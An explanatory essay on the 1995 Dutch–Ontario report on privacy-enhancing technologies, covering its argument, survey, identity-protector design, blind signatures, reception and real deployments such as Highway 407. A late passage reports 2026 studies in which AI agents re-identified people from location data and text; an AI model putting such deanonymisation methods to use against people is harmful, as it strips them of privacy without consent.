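# Ann Cavoukian and the 1995 Report "Privacy-Enhancing Technologies: The Path to Anonymity"

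## Who wrote the report and what it argued

*Privacy-Enhancing Technologies: The Path to Anonymity* is a two-volume report that the privacy regulators of the Netherlands and the Canadian province of Ontario published in August 1995. They argued that most information systems, from telephone networks to medical databases, could work without identifying their users, and they described the technologies that would make this possible. They called these privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), which protect privacy by minimising or eliminating the collection of identifiable data. Ann Cavoukian worked on the report for Ontario and John Borking for the Netherlands. Cavoukian later developed Privacy by Design, an approach to building privacy into systems from the start.

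The first volume, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (1995), is short and needs no technical knowledge. It contains the policy argument, a survey of technology suppliers in Ontario and the Netherlands, and five recommendations. The second, the Registratiekamer's *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (1995), contains the technical study, which came first despite the numbering.

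### The two offices and their people

The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner (IPC) oversees freedom of information and privacy in Ontario. The provincial legislature appoints the Commissioner, who does not answer to the government of the day. According to the IPC's *1995 Annual Report*, the office oversees ministries, most provincial agencies, municipalities, police, school boards and other public institutions, but not private companies. In the same report, Tom Wright, the Commissioner in 1995, called for a national law that would cover the private sector.

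Cavoukian was Wright's assistant commissioner. According to her CFP2002 conference biography, *Ann Cavoukian, Ph.D*, she ran a research branch in Ontario's Ministry of the Attorney General, joined the IPC in 1987 as its first Director of Compliance, and became assistant commissioner in 1990 and Commissioner in 1997. The witness list in the House of Commons of Canada's *A study of new technologies and privacy rights* still lists her as assistant commissioner on 12 March 1997, but by September she was addressing a workshop as Commissioner, according to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *A Message From the Commissioner* (1997).

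The Registratiekamer ("registration chamber") was the Dutch data protection authority, a predecessor of today's Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. It registered and supervised files of personal data under the privacy act of the time, the Wet persoonsregistraties. Peter Hustinx was its president and Borking its vice-president. The Danish Data Protection Agency's *Programme for the Open Session* (1995) lists both men with these titles. It is the timetable of the international data protection conference in Copenhagen, where Borking presented the joint study that September.

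Before it worked with Ontario, the Registratiekamer had carried out a study with the TNO Physics and Electronics Laboratory (TNO-FEL), part of the Dutch national institute for applied research. They asked what an engineer must keep in mind so that a system works effectively and efficiently without revealing the user's identity, and which kinds of information and communication technology can help. TNO-FEL inventoried the technologies and drew up example models for designers, while the Registratiekamer set the framework and the guidelines. Volume II lists three participants from each side. Borking, Henk van Rossum, who worked on technology, and the legal adviser Huib Gardeniers took part for the regulator. Joost Meijers, Paul Overbeek and Paul Verhaar came from the laboratory's telematics and information security group.

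No one from Ontario is on that list. The two offices then pooled their resources for Volume I, which summarises the Dutch study and adds the legal argument and the survey. Cavoukian described herself as a co-author of this volume in her introduction to the anniversary collection in which the IPC reprinted it. So the design method is Dutch, and Ontario contributed to the joint volume. This is consistent with *Laws, PETs and Other Technologies for Privacy Protection* (2001), in which Borking and the political scientist Charles Raab describe the report as a product of research into data protection, written "in association with" TNO-FEL and the Ontario office.

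### The argument of Volume I

The two offices began by observing that anyone who pays by credit card, makes a telephone call, files a tax return or subscribes to a magazine leaves a record under their name in a database. Organisations assume they must know who the person is. The regulators questioned this, arguing that many transactions can be both anonymous and authentic. When a customer pays cash, for example, the shopkeeper only needs to know that the banknote is genuine.

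The regulators wrote that people have no control over the databases that hold their details, and that the ability to remain anonymous is a key component of privacy. They expected the problem to grow as networks made it easier to link databases. They argued that reducing the amount of identifying data would restore much of the lost privacy while still letting organisations collect the information they needed.

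The regulators distinguished privacy from security. When someone asks an organisation how it protects privacy, it usually points to its security measures, which keep unauthorised people away from data it already has. Privacy in the regulators' sense starts earlier, with whether there was a good reason to collect the data at all, and then limits its use to legitimate purposes that the person has been told about. The health club used as an example in Volume I shows the difference. Its system has one file of what each member may use (tennis five times a month, squash four times, no golf) and another of what each member did use. Even if the club encrypted both files and guarded them perfectly, it would still have a record of who played what and when. The regulators called security a very important component of privacy, but they complained that organisations stopped there. Borking and Raab were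 still making the same complaint in 2001.

The regulators therefore wanted every designer to start by asking how much personal data the system truly needs in order to work. The question has to come before the design because the design can determine what data everyone who uses the system collects. In an example from Borking and Raab, a system has a mandatory date-of-birth field, so its users will collect birth dates whether or not their work requires them. The regulators thought that designers in 1995 rarely asked the question, because organisations preferred to collect as much data as possible, and called for a "minimalist" attitude instead. They already had a general answer from the Dutch study, which found that a system needs a user's identity at most when it grants the user rights and when it settles accounts, and often not even then.

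The next part of the argument is legal. The regulators wanted to show that needless identification already sat badly with accepted rules, and they relied on two international texts. One was the 1980 Guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on privacy and the flow of personal data across borders, which they described as an internationally acclaimed code of fair information practices. The other was Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 treaty on the automated processing of personal data. They took three principles from this body of rules:

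- Purpose specification: an organisation may collect only data that are relevant and sufficient for a stated purpose, and not excessive for it.
- Use limitation: it may then use the data only for that purpose, unless the person consents to another.
- Transparency, or openness: people have a right to know what data an organisation has about them, who can see the data and what they are for.

None of these principles mentions anonymity, but the regulators derived a case for it by treating a person's identity as one more item of data. They reasoned that if a service can run without a person's name, the name is excessive for the purpose, and an organisation that asks for it must explain to the person why. Ontario's and the Netherlands' own statutes contained the same principles, as did the European Union directive then in draft. The regulators concluded that "in some situations" unnecessary collection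 of identifiable data might bear directly on whether an organisation was complying with the law.

The caution was sensible, because a lot depends on how the organisation words its purpose. A shop that takes names in order to process payments is collecting too much if an anonymous payment would do. If it says instead that it wants to study each customer's buying habits, it does need some way of recognising the customer, and the principle of purpose specification becomes a much weaker objection. Volume I contains no answer to this case, although the regulators suspected that many organisations wanted identifiable data for such profiles.

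The report's last claim was that the necessary technology already existed. The regulators pointed to cryptographic techniques such as the blind signature, a digital signature on a message whose content the signer cannot see, and to the "identity protector", their name for the part of a system that controls where a user's identity is disclosed. They wrote that the will to use such things was lacking. Meijers (1996), one of the TNO-FEL participants, agreed in *Digitale politie agent moet onze privacy beschermen*, an article for Dutch security specialists, that the techniques existed and that developers and their clients often had not heard of them. But Meijers also saw organisational and legal problems that willingness alone would not solve. Some of the schemes need a trusted third party, an intermediary that keeps the link between a person and a pseudonym secret, and Meijers asked which independent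 body could and would take on that job and what its legal position would be.

### The survey

The regulators also wanted evidence of what was on the market. They telephoned 100 information technology suppliers, 50 in Ontario and 50 in the Netherlands, with a short questionnaire and asked for brochures and technical specifications. The sample included product vendors, software developers, consultants and online services. The regulators counted only products that had moved beyond laboratory testing. They also approached a small number of organisations that might use such products.

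| Share of suppliers answering yes | Ontario | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| **Products that keep users anonymous** | | |
| Available now | 10.0% | 33.3% |
| May be available in the future | 8.0% | 28.6% |
| Asked to develop them | 6.0% | 33.3% |
| **Products that protect the security of information** | | |
| Available now | 56.0% | 81.0% |
| May be available in the future | 12.0% | 66.7% |
| Asked to develop them | 32.0% | 76.2% |

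The tables in Volume I give percentages without the number of replies, but that number can be estimated from the percentages. Ontario's figures fit 50 replies, so the 10% is five suppliers. The Dutch figures give whole numbers of companies only if 21 or 42 suppliers replied, and 21 is much more likely because 42 would require every count to be even. If so, the Dutch third is seven companies, and more than half of the Dutch sample did not reply.

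The percentages are very rough because the numbers are so small. Even if the suppliers had been a random sample, five out of 50 would be compatible with a true share of about 4% to 21%, and seven out of 21 with about 17% to 55%. But the regulators chose companies that they thought might offer such products, which probably pushes the figures up. The survey is therefore a poor guide to the size of the market or to how far the Dutch were ahead. It does support the finding that, in both places, security products were much more common than anonymity products among the suppliers who answered, since the gap is too wide to be explained by a few stray answers.

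What Ontario suppliers counted as anonymity was mostly the prepaid card, which a customer loads with money and which carries no name. There was also a remailer, a service that strips the sender's identity from a message before passing it on. Half of the Dutch products were applications designed to keep records anonymous, for instance in payroll or tax systems. Encryption accounted for one in eight of the Dutch anonymity products and none of Ontario's. The only company that the regulators named for work on blind signatures was DigiCash, the Dutch firm of David Chaum, who invented them. This is thin support for the claim that the technology was ready, because simple forms of it were on sale but the cryptographic forms that the regulators most wanted had hardly reached the market. All the suppliers who developed systems said they could easily build in anonymity if a client asked, but nobody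 had tested this.

Most respondents said that they put little effort into anonymity because their customers did not want it, and that they would reconsider if that changed. The regulators found this encouraging, since awareness can grow, but a supplier could easily tell a privacy regulator this without meaning it. Lack of demand also describes Ontario, where three of 50 companies had been asked to develop such products, better than the Netherlands, where a third of suppliers had.

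It is also unclear whose demand this was, because a supplier's customers are mostly the organisations that run the systems, not the people whose data go into them. The regulators wrote in Volume I that consumers were increasingly insisting on privacy and would take their business away from companies that neglected it. Even if they were right, public concern would affect suppliers only through what those organisations asked for, and the regulators themselves guessed that most organisations would rather collect more identifiable data than less.

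The regulators could not use the survey to check that guess. They gave no figures for user organisations because so few had replied, but they did report a handful of cases. One government body in Ontario let its staff contact the human resources department anonymously. In the Netherlands, one bank produced internal reports without client names, another used numbers in place of names, and a third company kept personal data separate from other data and linked the two through a numbering system. The regulators did not survey the public, so their statements about public awareness rest on their own impressions and those of suppliers.

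Perhaps the most telling result was that respondents tended to use "privacy" and "confidentiality" as synonyms, and that most suppliers, when the regulators asked what they offered to protect privacy, named security products. The argument had started from this confusion. The regulators admitted that none of the results surprised them, and that they had wanted some evidence for what people in the field already believed.

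### The recommendations

The five recommendations follow more from the argument than from the survey. First, the regulators asked for international design standards that would oblige designers to examine whether each process in a system needs the user's identity, and to explicitly consider the identity protector. Second, they recommended that anyone designing or revising a system keep the collection and retention of identifiable data to an absolute minimum. Third, they recommended letting people decide whether a system reveals or keeps their identity, which goes well beyond the right to be told about it.

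The other two recommendations were for privacy commissioners. One was to educate the public about these technologies and encourage organisations to adopt them, which the regulators did not expect industry to do. The other was to ask organisations to review their use of identifiable data. Where the collection was unnecessary, commissioners should, "where appropriate", take further action under existing law.

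This last recommendation had more force in the Netherlands than in Ontario, because the Registratiekamer supervised companies, while Wright's office had no authority over the banks and shops that feature prominently in Volume I. According to *Netherlands*, a Statewatch news item on the report, the Registratiekamer's president, Hustinx, estimated that introducing the technology nationwide would cost about 200 million guilders a year, partly offset by lower spending on security. He also said that the Registratiekamer would eventually take measures against companies that carried on in the traditional way.

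## How the report tells a designer to remove identity from a system

In Volume II, the Dutch team set out a three-phase procedure for deciding how much personal data a system needs. In the analysis phase, the designer works out which parts of the system use people's identities and whether they have to. In the design phase, the designer decides which point in the system identities should not pass. In the implementation phase, the designer applies techniques to keep them from passing it.

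The team contrasted "conventional" systems with the kind they wanted, a "privacy information system", which reveals a user's identity only to combat fraud. A designer can build one by recording no data, or by recording data but leaving out whatever identifies the person. The team concentrated on the second method, which lets an organisation keep most of its records but works only if the remaining data do not reveal who the person is.

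### Analysis: which processes need an identity

The designer begins with a model of four elements:

- The user representation acts for the user inside the system. It can be a bank account number or a smart card.
- The service-provider representation acts for the organisation and controls access.
- The services are what the user came for, such as information, a telephone connection or a payment.
- The database consists of a privileges file and an audit file, like the health club's records of what each member may use and did use.

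These elements exchange data, and a name can spread through any connection between them.

The designer then asks whether each of five processes that use the model would still work without the user's identity. The team answered as follows.

| Process | What happens | Does it need the user's identity? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The provider decides what a new user may do | Sometimes | A proof of entitlement is usually enough, but some proofs come from systems that use names |
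| Identification and authentication | The user presents a card or user ID, then a PIN or password | No | The user can go by an internal representation |
| Access control | The system checks each request against the user's privileges | No | The check can refer to the same representation |
| Auditing | The system records which services someone used, and for how long | No | It only has to record what a representation did |
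| Accounting | The provider charges for use or acts on misuse | Sometimes | A user who breaks the rules may have to answer for it personally |

In a conventional system, all five processes use the identity.

Authorisation takes the most ingenuity, and the report lists several ways to grant rights to people without knowing who they are. An insurer can increase a driver's no-claims discount each year under a pseudo-identity. A hotel guest can get into the swimming pool by showing a room key. A hospital can vouch that the holder of a pseudo-identity is disabled and qualifies for a parking permit. Employees who change jobs can carry their pension rights to a new fund under a new pseudo-identity. People over 65 can travel at half price by proving only their age.

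The exceptions arise mostly outside the system. A visa applicant, for example, has to prove their nationality, usually with a passport, which contains their name. The designer of the visa system cannot change this alone. Many other systems have the same problem, so how much identity a designer can remove from a system depends partly on the systems it relies on.

The "no" in the middle three rows means only that the system can run on a number in place of a name. If someone uses the same number for ten years, the audit file accumulates ten years of history under it. The team noted that constantly changing the user representation makes it harder to link to the user, but did not make this a condition of answering "no".

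### Design: where to put the identity protector

The designer now places the identity protector on one of the connections between the elements. Its job mirrors that of the service-provider representation, which guards the organisation's services against users. The identity protector guards the user's identity against the organisation. It has five functions:

- It reports and controls each occasion on which the system reveals the identity.
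- It generates pseudo-identities.
- It translates pseudo-identities into identities and back.
- It converts one pseudo-identity into another.
- It combats misuse.

The identity protector can be a function inside the system, a device that the user controls, such as a smart card, or a separate system run by a third party that both the user and the service provider trust. It splits the system into an identity domain, where the user's identity is accessible, and one or more pseudo domains, where it is not. "Privacy-Enhancing Technologies: The Path to Anonymity" tells designers to "minimize the identity domain".

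The smallest step is to hide the user's identity only from a service and its other users. Volume II uses the example of caller identification on digital telephone networks, which was new at the time. A caller who blocks their number is anonymous to the person they call, but the telephone company still knows who is calling because it has to bill them. The team wanted numbers to be blocked by default, with callers able to turn blocking off, so that nobody would have to act to stay private. They also wanted people to be able to refuse anonymous calls, and accepted that the police and emergency lines might override the block.

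A designer who moves the protector in front of the database also keeps the identity out of the organisation's records. In another example, a large company logs its outgoing calls under a code that changes daily instead of the employee's name. The company can still calculate waiting times and charge each department for its calls. But the rest of the system still handles the employee's identity, so employees have to trust it as well as the log.

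The furthest position for the identity protector is between the user representation and the rest of the system. The identity domain then contains only the user's own card or portable computer, the only part the user has to trust. This makes authorisation harder, because the provider must establish what someone may do without learning who they are. The team also warned that the connection between the user's device and the rest of the system needs strong protection against intruders.

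The report's example of this arrangement removes identity less completely than the diagram does. A department head draws up an access profile for a new employee and sends it, without a name, to the systems manager, who sets up the account and sends back a user ID and password. The systems manager never learns who the employee is, but the department head knows and can identify the employee if something goes wrong. The computer system no longer holds the employee's identity, but both sides have to trust the department head with it.

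When several organisations serve the same user, the identity protector can give the user a different pseudo-identity for each one. A hospital can then ask an insurer whether a patient's insurance covers a treatment without either of them needing the patient's name. The hospital sends the question through the protector, which converts the pseudo-identity the hospital uses for the patient into the one the insurer uses.

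### Implementation: signatures and pseudonyms

Up to this point, the report describes what the identity protector does but not how it works. To build one, the team recommended cryptographic techniques that came largely from David Chaum, who wrote or co-wrote eight of the 43 entries in Volume II's bibliography. In *Security without Identification Card Computers to make Big Brother Obsolete*, Chaum (1985) had proposed that people carry their own small computer and use a different pseudonym with every organisation.

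The basic tool is the digital signature. The signer has a private key and publishes a matching public key. To sign a document, the signer's computer reduces it to a short number, called a hash value, and transforms that number with the private key. Anyone can check the result with the public key, but only the signer can feasibly produce it. The Dutch licensing authority could sign an electronic driving licence this way, and a car rental company could check it without contacting the authority.

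If a bank signs a customer's digital banknote with an ordinary signature, it sees the note's number and can recognise the note when a shop pays it in. A blind signature prevents this by hiding the number from the bank. Volume II explains this only by analogy, using the carbon-paper envelope that Chaum had used. A customer seals a blank note in an envelope lined with carbon paper. The bank stamps "ten dollars" on the outside and deducts the money from the customer's account. The carbon paper copies the stamp onto the note, which the customer takes out and spends. The bank cannot tell whose note it was because it has stamped thousands of identical envelopes.

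Chaum's article also explains the method mathematically. It uses the RSA signature scheme, in which all results are remainders after division by a fixed number *n*. Suppose the bank publishes *n* = 33 and the exponent *e* = 3, and keeps the exponent *d* = 7 secret. Raising a number to the power 3 and the result to the power 7, or the other way round, gives back the original number.

1. The customer's computer picks a note number, 5, and a random blinding factor, 2. It raises the blinding factor to the public exponent (2³ = 8) and multiplies the result by the note number. This gives 40, which leaves a remainder of 7. The bank receives only the 7.
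2. The bank signs by raising 7 to its secret power, 7. The remainder is 28, which it sends back.
3. The customer's computer divides 28 by the blinding factor and gets 14. This is the bank's signature on the number 5, which the bank has never seen.
4. A shop checks the note by cubing 14. The result is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, the note number.

The blinding comes off so neatly because the secret exponent turns the blinding factor's cube back into the factor itself. For a note number *m* and a blinding factor *r*,

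(*m* · *r*ᵉ)ᵈ = *m*ᵈ · *r* (mod *n*),

and dividing by *r* leaves *m*ᵈ, the ordinary signature on *m*.

When the shop pays the note in, the bank sees 5 and 14, but its record of the withdrawal contains 7 and 28. It cannot match them because other notes fit that record equally well. For instance, a note numbered 4 with a blinding factor of 10 would also have reached the bank as 7. Chaum pointed out that exactly one blinding factor would connect any given withdrawal to any given note, so more computing power would not help the bank. This is why he called the payments "unconditionally" untraceable.

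The bank's own protection against forgery is weaker, because it relies only on a calculation being too long to carry out. The numbers in this example are too small to provide any security, since anyone can factor 33 into 3 times 11 and work out the secret exponent. Chaum had numbers of 200 digits in mind. A forger could also bypass the bank by picking a signature, say 2, cubing it and presenting the result, 8, as the note number. Chaum prevented this by accepting only note numbers with a special pattern, which a number made this way would almost never have. To stop people from spending a note twice, the bank keeps a list of the note numbers it has already accepted.

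The appendix on digital cash compares blind signatures with two simpler ways to pay anonymously. A bank can leave customers' names and account numbers off the statements it sends to shopkeepers, which requires no new technology but leaves the customer dependent on the bank. Customers can also use prepaid cards, but a unique serial number in the card could link it to the account the customer loaded it from. The report repeatedly warns designers about such automatically generated numbers, which let an identity get past the identity protector. Of the three methods, only blind signatures do not rely on the bank's discretion.

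The same idea lets users prove their rights. A user takes a separate pseudonym for each provider, PID-1 to PID-*n*, so the providers cannot combine their files. In Chaum's version of the analogy, all the pseudonyms are on one slip of paper, and each organisation gets an envelope with a window that shows only its own. A signature across the envelope marks the whole slip, so the user can obtain a right under one pseudonym and prove it under another. To stop people from taking several pseudonyms with the same organisation, Chaum proposed an agency that would check thumbprints and certify each person once. The agency would hold the prints, but nobody could connect them to the pseudonyms.

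### Fraud and the trusted third party

The other way to manage pseudonyms is to give the list to a trusted third party, which Volume II calls a sort of electronic attorney. Users trust it to keep their identities secret, and providers trust it to reveal a user's identity "if conditions require", for example when someone has misused the service.

The report's main answer to the objection that anonymity protects cheats is to prevent fraud where possible, as with digital cash that nobody can spend twice. Where that fails, the identity protector may disclose the user's identity to the provider or the police. In the report's example, a user does not pay a bill that the provider sent through the intermediary. After a reminder, the intermediary can reveal the user's name, or collect the debt itself and keep the name secret. Users should always have the chance to show that an accusation is false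 before anyone reveals their identity, since in this case the first bill may never have arrived. After settling the matter, they can start again under a new pseudonym.

The right to reply protects users well against a careless provider, but not against what might happen to the third party. The third party could use the list that identifies a cheat to identify every other user. A court or government could compel it to hand over the list, or an intruder could copy it, and users might not hear about it first. The team did not specify who decides whether conditions require disclosure. For the driving licence, they would have reserved the power for "organizations like law enforcement agencies", which limits who may ask but still requires the list to exist.

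Chaum's scheme does not need such a list. Even if all the organisations pooled their records and tapped every line, they could not link the pseudonyms by breaking the cryptography. Under Chaum's proposal, a shop that sells on credit gets the customer's permission in advance to blacklist them, and issues a signed clearance when they pay. A customer who cannot show all their clearances gets no more credit, but nobody learns their name. Chaum also suggested issuing clearances early enough to resolve mistakes before people need them.

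A lockout does not recover the money, however, and Chaum acknowledged that a person can always go underground. A lockout also would not help police find out who was driving. A system can name people against their will only if someone can link them to their identity, so the choice between the two approaches depends on whether a service needs that power. An operator that can take payment in advance mostly does not need it. Volume II offers designers both techniques without telling them to settle that question first, and they would be more likely to pick the trusted third party because it is easier to build.

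### What the remaining data reveal

Neither approach helps if the data attached to a pseudonym are enough to identify its owner. In the appendix on medical records, the team considered filing all of a patient's medical data under one pseudo-identity, so that researchers, pharmacists and insurers could use the records without names. But they admitted that someone might use all this information to trace the patient. They therefore preferred to give the patient a different pseudo-identity for each party, with a trusted third party to bring the data together when necessary.

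Separate pseudonyms stop the insurer and the pharmacist from combining their files. They do much less to protect a patient when a single file already holds many details, and the team wrote that medical researchers want illnesses, treatments and habits such as smoking and exercise all together. Those details could identify the patient, so the claim under the appendix's diagram that nobody can do this without the identity protector's help is too strong.

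UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on half a million British volunteers, stores names, addresses and dates of birth separately from the data it gives to researchers. Researchers recently put some of this data online by accident, including hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people. A *Guardian* reporter then used a consenting volunteer's month and year of birth and the details of a major operation to find her hospital records, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. Rocher and Morley argue in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that such records are often unique even in incomplete datasets.

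UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, replied in March 2026 that the volunteer had supplied the facts herself and that there was no evidence of anyone being identified against their will. One volunteer's case cannot show how many of the 400,000 are identifiable. But relatives and colleagues often know when someone was born and when they had an operation, and they would not need that person's permission to look for their record. Collins also conceded that the possibility of identification "can never be completely removed".

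Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, measured how often AI agents could identify people from location data. The agents were programs built on large language models that search the web and weigh what they find. The researchers simulated three weeks of smartphone locations around the real home and work addresses of 43 consenting people in Switzerland. Without being given any names, the agents correctly named 18 of the 43 and gave one wrong name. Each person took an average of 17 minutes and cost $2.24. The success rate may not hold elsewhere, because real location data can be messier and Swiss public registers helped the agents. The low cost is probably the more general finding, because most people used to be protected by the effort a skilled investigator would need to identify them.

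Removing more of the obvious clues from a text does not necessarily hide the person's identity. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people, and the best AI models named the person in almost half of them. Wen and Li then masked named entities, such as organisations and places, in a sample of the interviews where models had identified the person. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of these. The people in this test had all introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, so they were easier to find than an average patient would be.

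Text written under separate pseudonyms may be enough to link them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later profile, left out a year in between, and tried to match the halves among 10,000 candidates. They matched about a third of the users, with 99% of the matches correct. In a test with film discussions, profiles that contained more were much easier to match. At 90% precision, they linked 3.1% of users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. Two halves of one account are probably more alike than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps apart, so these rates may be too high for careful users.

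These results favour the parts of Volume II that reduce the data over those that replace the name. The team suggested that a caller who buys five $5 telephone cards has more privacy than one who buys a single $25 card, because each card has a shorter history. Chaum likewise wanted people to change pseudonyms periodically and limit the detail in what they prove, to defend against statistical inference. Both measures suit payments and telephone calls, where the provider does not need the history.

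The report's techniques for removing identity do not suit medical research, which needs long, detailed records of the same person. UK Biobank used to send researchers copies of its data, but now lets most of them analyse it only on its own secure platform. For records like these, that security measure has to provide much of the protection that the Dutch team assigned to the identity protector.

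## How the report was received and tried out

Tom Wright, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, wrote in his office's 1995 annual report that the international response to the joint study had been "swift, enthusiastic and uniformly positive". But Cavoukian (2010) wrote in a footnote in *Privacy by design* that when she and Borking first presented the paper in Brussels in 1995, the commissioners in attendance met it with silence, and that the message took another three years to catch on.

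Cavoukian almost certainly meant the heads of privacy regulators, not members of the European Commission, since she used the same title for herself and Hustinx. The meeting is harder to identify. Borking's presentation that September was in Copenhagen, so Brussels was either a separate meeting or a slip of memory. *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015) gives a third version, in which privacy and data protection commissioners held a discussion in 1995 about how to shape technology according to privacy principles, and this discussion produced the term "privacy-enhancing technologies". That version suggests more interest than silence does, but it was written twenty years later.

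Wright did not name anyone who had responded, and he was describing his office's achievements to the legislature it answers to. Cavoukian was in the room, so she is the better witness to what happened there, but she was writing fifteen years later about a radical idea that had since been accepted. Both accounts could be right if the enthusiasm came from people who read the report afterwards and Wright did not count silence as a response.

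Kevin O'Connor, Australia's Privacy Commissioner, discussed the report at a conference in Canberra in February 1996. Young (1996) posted an excerpt, titled *Report on Privacy Enhancing*, to the mailing list of the cypherpunks, who promoted cryptography as a defence of privacy. O'Connor found the suggestions "intriguing" and thought that the concerns of law enforcement "should not be insuperable obstacles", but he worried about the registration of digital signatures and public keys. Businesses and governments will trust a signature only if someone keeps a reliable register of whose key is whose, and such a register is itself a record of identities. This is a good objection to ordinary digital signatures, but it has less force against digital cash with blind signatures, where everyone needs to trust the bank's key and not the customer's.

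Young had also asked the list where to get the report, and six hours later he answered his own question in *PET* (Young, 1996). Volume I was on the IPC's website, which the office had launched the previous November, and a Dutch university site explained the identity protector. He wrote that Australia, Canada and the Netherlands seemed "far ahead of the US" in promoting privacy-enhancing technologies. Both posts came from Young on the same day, so they show that the report reached the cypherpunks but not that the group took it up.

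### How the term spread

In 1997 Goldberg, Wagner and Brewer used the term in the title of a research paper, *Privacy-enhancing technologies for the Internet*, which surveyed tools for anonymous email, browsing and payment. They drew on Chaum and the cypherpunks and did not cite the regulators' report. They ended with a paraphrase of the cypherpunks' credo, "privacy through technology, not through legislation", whereas the regulators had argued for technology on the basis of legislation. The three researchers may have picked up the term from the mailing list, but they could also have put the same ordinary words together themselves.

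Legal scholars also took an interest. Herbert Burkert contributed a chapter, "Privacy-Enhancing Technologies: Typology, Critique, Vision", to *Technology and Privacy* (Agre and Rotenberg, 1997).

Governments adopted the term in 1998, which fits Cavoukian's memory of a three-year delay. *Inventory of Privacy-Enhancing Technologies (PETs)* (Hall, 2002) reports that ministers at an OECD conference in Ottawa that year promised to "encourage the use of privacy-enhancing technologies". But the term's meaning had become looser. The 1995 definition required a technology to reduce identifiable data. Hall, an executive of a software industry association who prepared the inventory for the OECD, counted any technology that helps to protect personal privacy, from tools that provide anonymity to tools that let users choose when to disclose their data.

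The IPC contributed to this change. Stalder (2002) points out in *The Failure of Privacy Enhancing Technologies (PETs) and the Voiding of Privacy* that the IPC cautiously supported the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a standard that lets a browser compare a website's privacy policy with the user's own preferences. The IPC hoped that better-informed people would choose companies with better policies. But P3P sets no minimum standard, and a site that uses it can collect as much data as before. Karen Coyle objected that P3P made the tracking of users manageable instead of fighting it. The popularity of the term is therefore weak evidence that people had accepted the 1995 report's argument.

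### Highway 407

Volume II also applied its method to road pricing. Drivers would pay in advance and carry a transponder, a small device behind the windscreen that sensors over the road can read. The team warned that the transponder's serial number could undo the drivers' anonymity.

Ontario tried a similar scheme on Highway 407, a toll road north of Toronto that has no toll booths. Sensors log each car's transponder as the car enters and leaves. If a car has no transponder, a camera reads its rear licence plate, and the operator looks up the owner in the province's vehicle database and sends a bill.

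The Highway 407 scheme did not grow out of the report, so it is better evidence of whether the idea works than of the report's influence. The Ontario Transportation Capital Corporation (OTCC), which was responsible for the road, had already included privacy in its request for proposals in September 1993, according to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *407 Express Toll Route* (1998). The IPC first met the OTCC in May 1994 and published a general paper on such systems, *Eyes on the Road* (1995), five months before the joint report.

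When the IPC proposed an anonymous account, the OTCC wanted its holders to come to the operations centre whenever they added money. The IPC refused because it wanted the anonymous account to be as convenient as the ordinary one. After long discussions, the OTCC got banks and trust companies to accept the payments without asking for identification.

In 1998, a driver could open an account at the operations centre or a participating vehicle licensing office without giving a name. The driver paid a $10 activation fee plus tax, a refundable $50 transponder deposit and $50 towards tolls, which was meant to last about a month. The OTCC supplied a booklet of payment slips with the account number on them, and the driver could take a slip and cash to any bank. At the end of each trip, the transponder showed a green light if all was well, yellow if the balance had dropped below $10, and red if the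 money had run out. After a red light, the camera photographed the licence plate and the owner got a bill.

Anonymous drivers paid the same rates as everyone else, but they had to pay in advance and received no statements. They also could not prove that a lost transponder was theirs. Unless they reported the loss, whoever found it could return it and collect the deposit and remaining balance.

The account meets the requirements of the analysis phase in Volume II, because prepayment removes the need for a name and the account number serves as a pseudo-identity. But the number stays the same from trip to trip. The operations centre offered to review drivers' past tolls and advise them how much to prepay, so it evidently kept some history for each account.

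This matters most when an account runs out of money. The IPC wrote that drivers then lost their anonymity for the trips they took while in default. But the system photographed the plate of a car whose transponder it had just read, so anyone who combined the two records could also attach a name to the earlier trips. Volume II had warned about this danger. The main protection was legislation that allowed the OTCC to use personal information only for collecting tolls and managing traffic.

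The account still exists but has become less convenient. 407 ETR's *Anonymous Accounts*, a page from the road's current operator, tells drivers to phone at least 48 hours ahead for an appointment at the head office, where they pay a $57.50 deposit and $200 towards tolls. They can lose their anonymity if the balance falls below zero, if they install the transponder incorrectly, if a camera photographs the car by mistake, or if the law requires it in a criminal investigation. The last condition implies that something in the operator's records can lead to the driver, so the account falls short of the unconditional anonymity that Chaum had in mind.

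Closing the account can also reveal a name. Under 407 ETR's *Anonymous User Transponder Lease Agreement*, the company refunds any remaining balance by cheque, which normally needs a payee.

Neither the IPC's paper nor the operator's pages give the number of anonymous users. The account shows that a large toll system can offer anonymity and still collect its money, but not that many drivers want it. Low numbers would not prove that few drivers want it, because a driver who does nothing is billed through the licence plate, while an anonymous one has to make an appointment and tie up more than $250. The Dutch team had wanted the opposite default for caller identification.

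### A hospital database and a remailer

In June 1997 an international software company released a hospital information system that came closer to the report's own design, because it had an identity protector. As Borking and Raab describe it, a doctor logs in by name, and the system finds the doctor's internal number and encrypts it into a pseudo-identity, which it uses to look up the doctor's patients. When the doctor selects a patient, the system turns the patient's number into a pseudo-identity too, and finds the appointments filed under the two pseudo-identities. Someone who stole the appointments table would see no names and could not use a patient's name to find the appointments.

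The identity protector added 1% to the cost of the system and did not slow it down in a test. The result is encouraging, but it is a single case from an advocate of the method, and the company had designed the system with an identity protector from the beginning. Borking and Raab warned that adding one to an old system could be very expensive. They also noted that the protection ends once an authorised user prints the decrypted data or moves them to another system.

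The trusted third party had a harder test in anon.penet.fi, a Finnish remailer that gave each user a pseudonym and kept a secret table of real email addresses so that people could reply. It had 200,000 accounts when Finnish police raided it in February 1995, six months before the report came out. According to Stalder, the Church of Scientology had alleged that someone was using the service to publish its copyrighted material, and the operator, Johan Helsingius, eventually had to reveal at least one user's identity. Helsingius closed the service in 1996.

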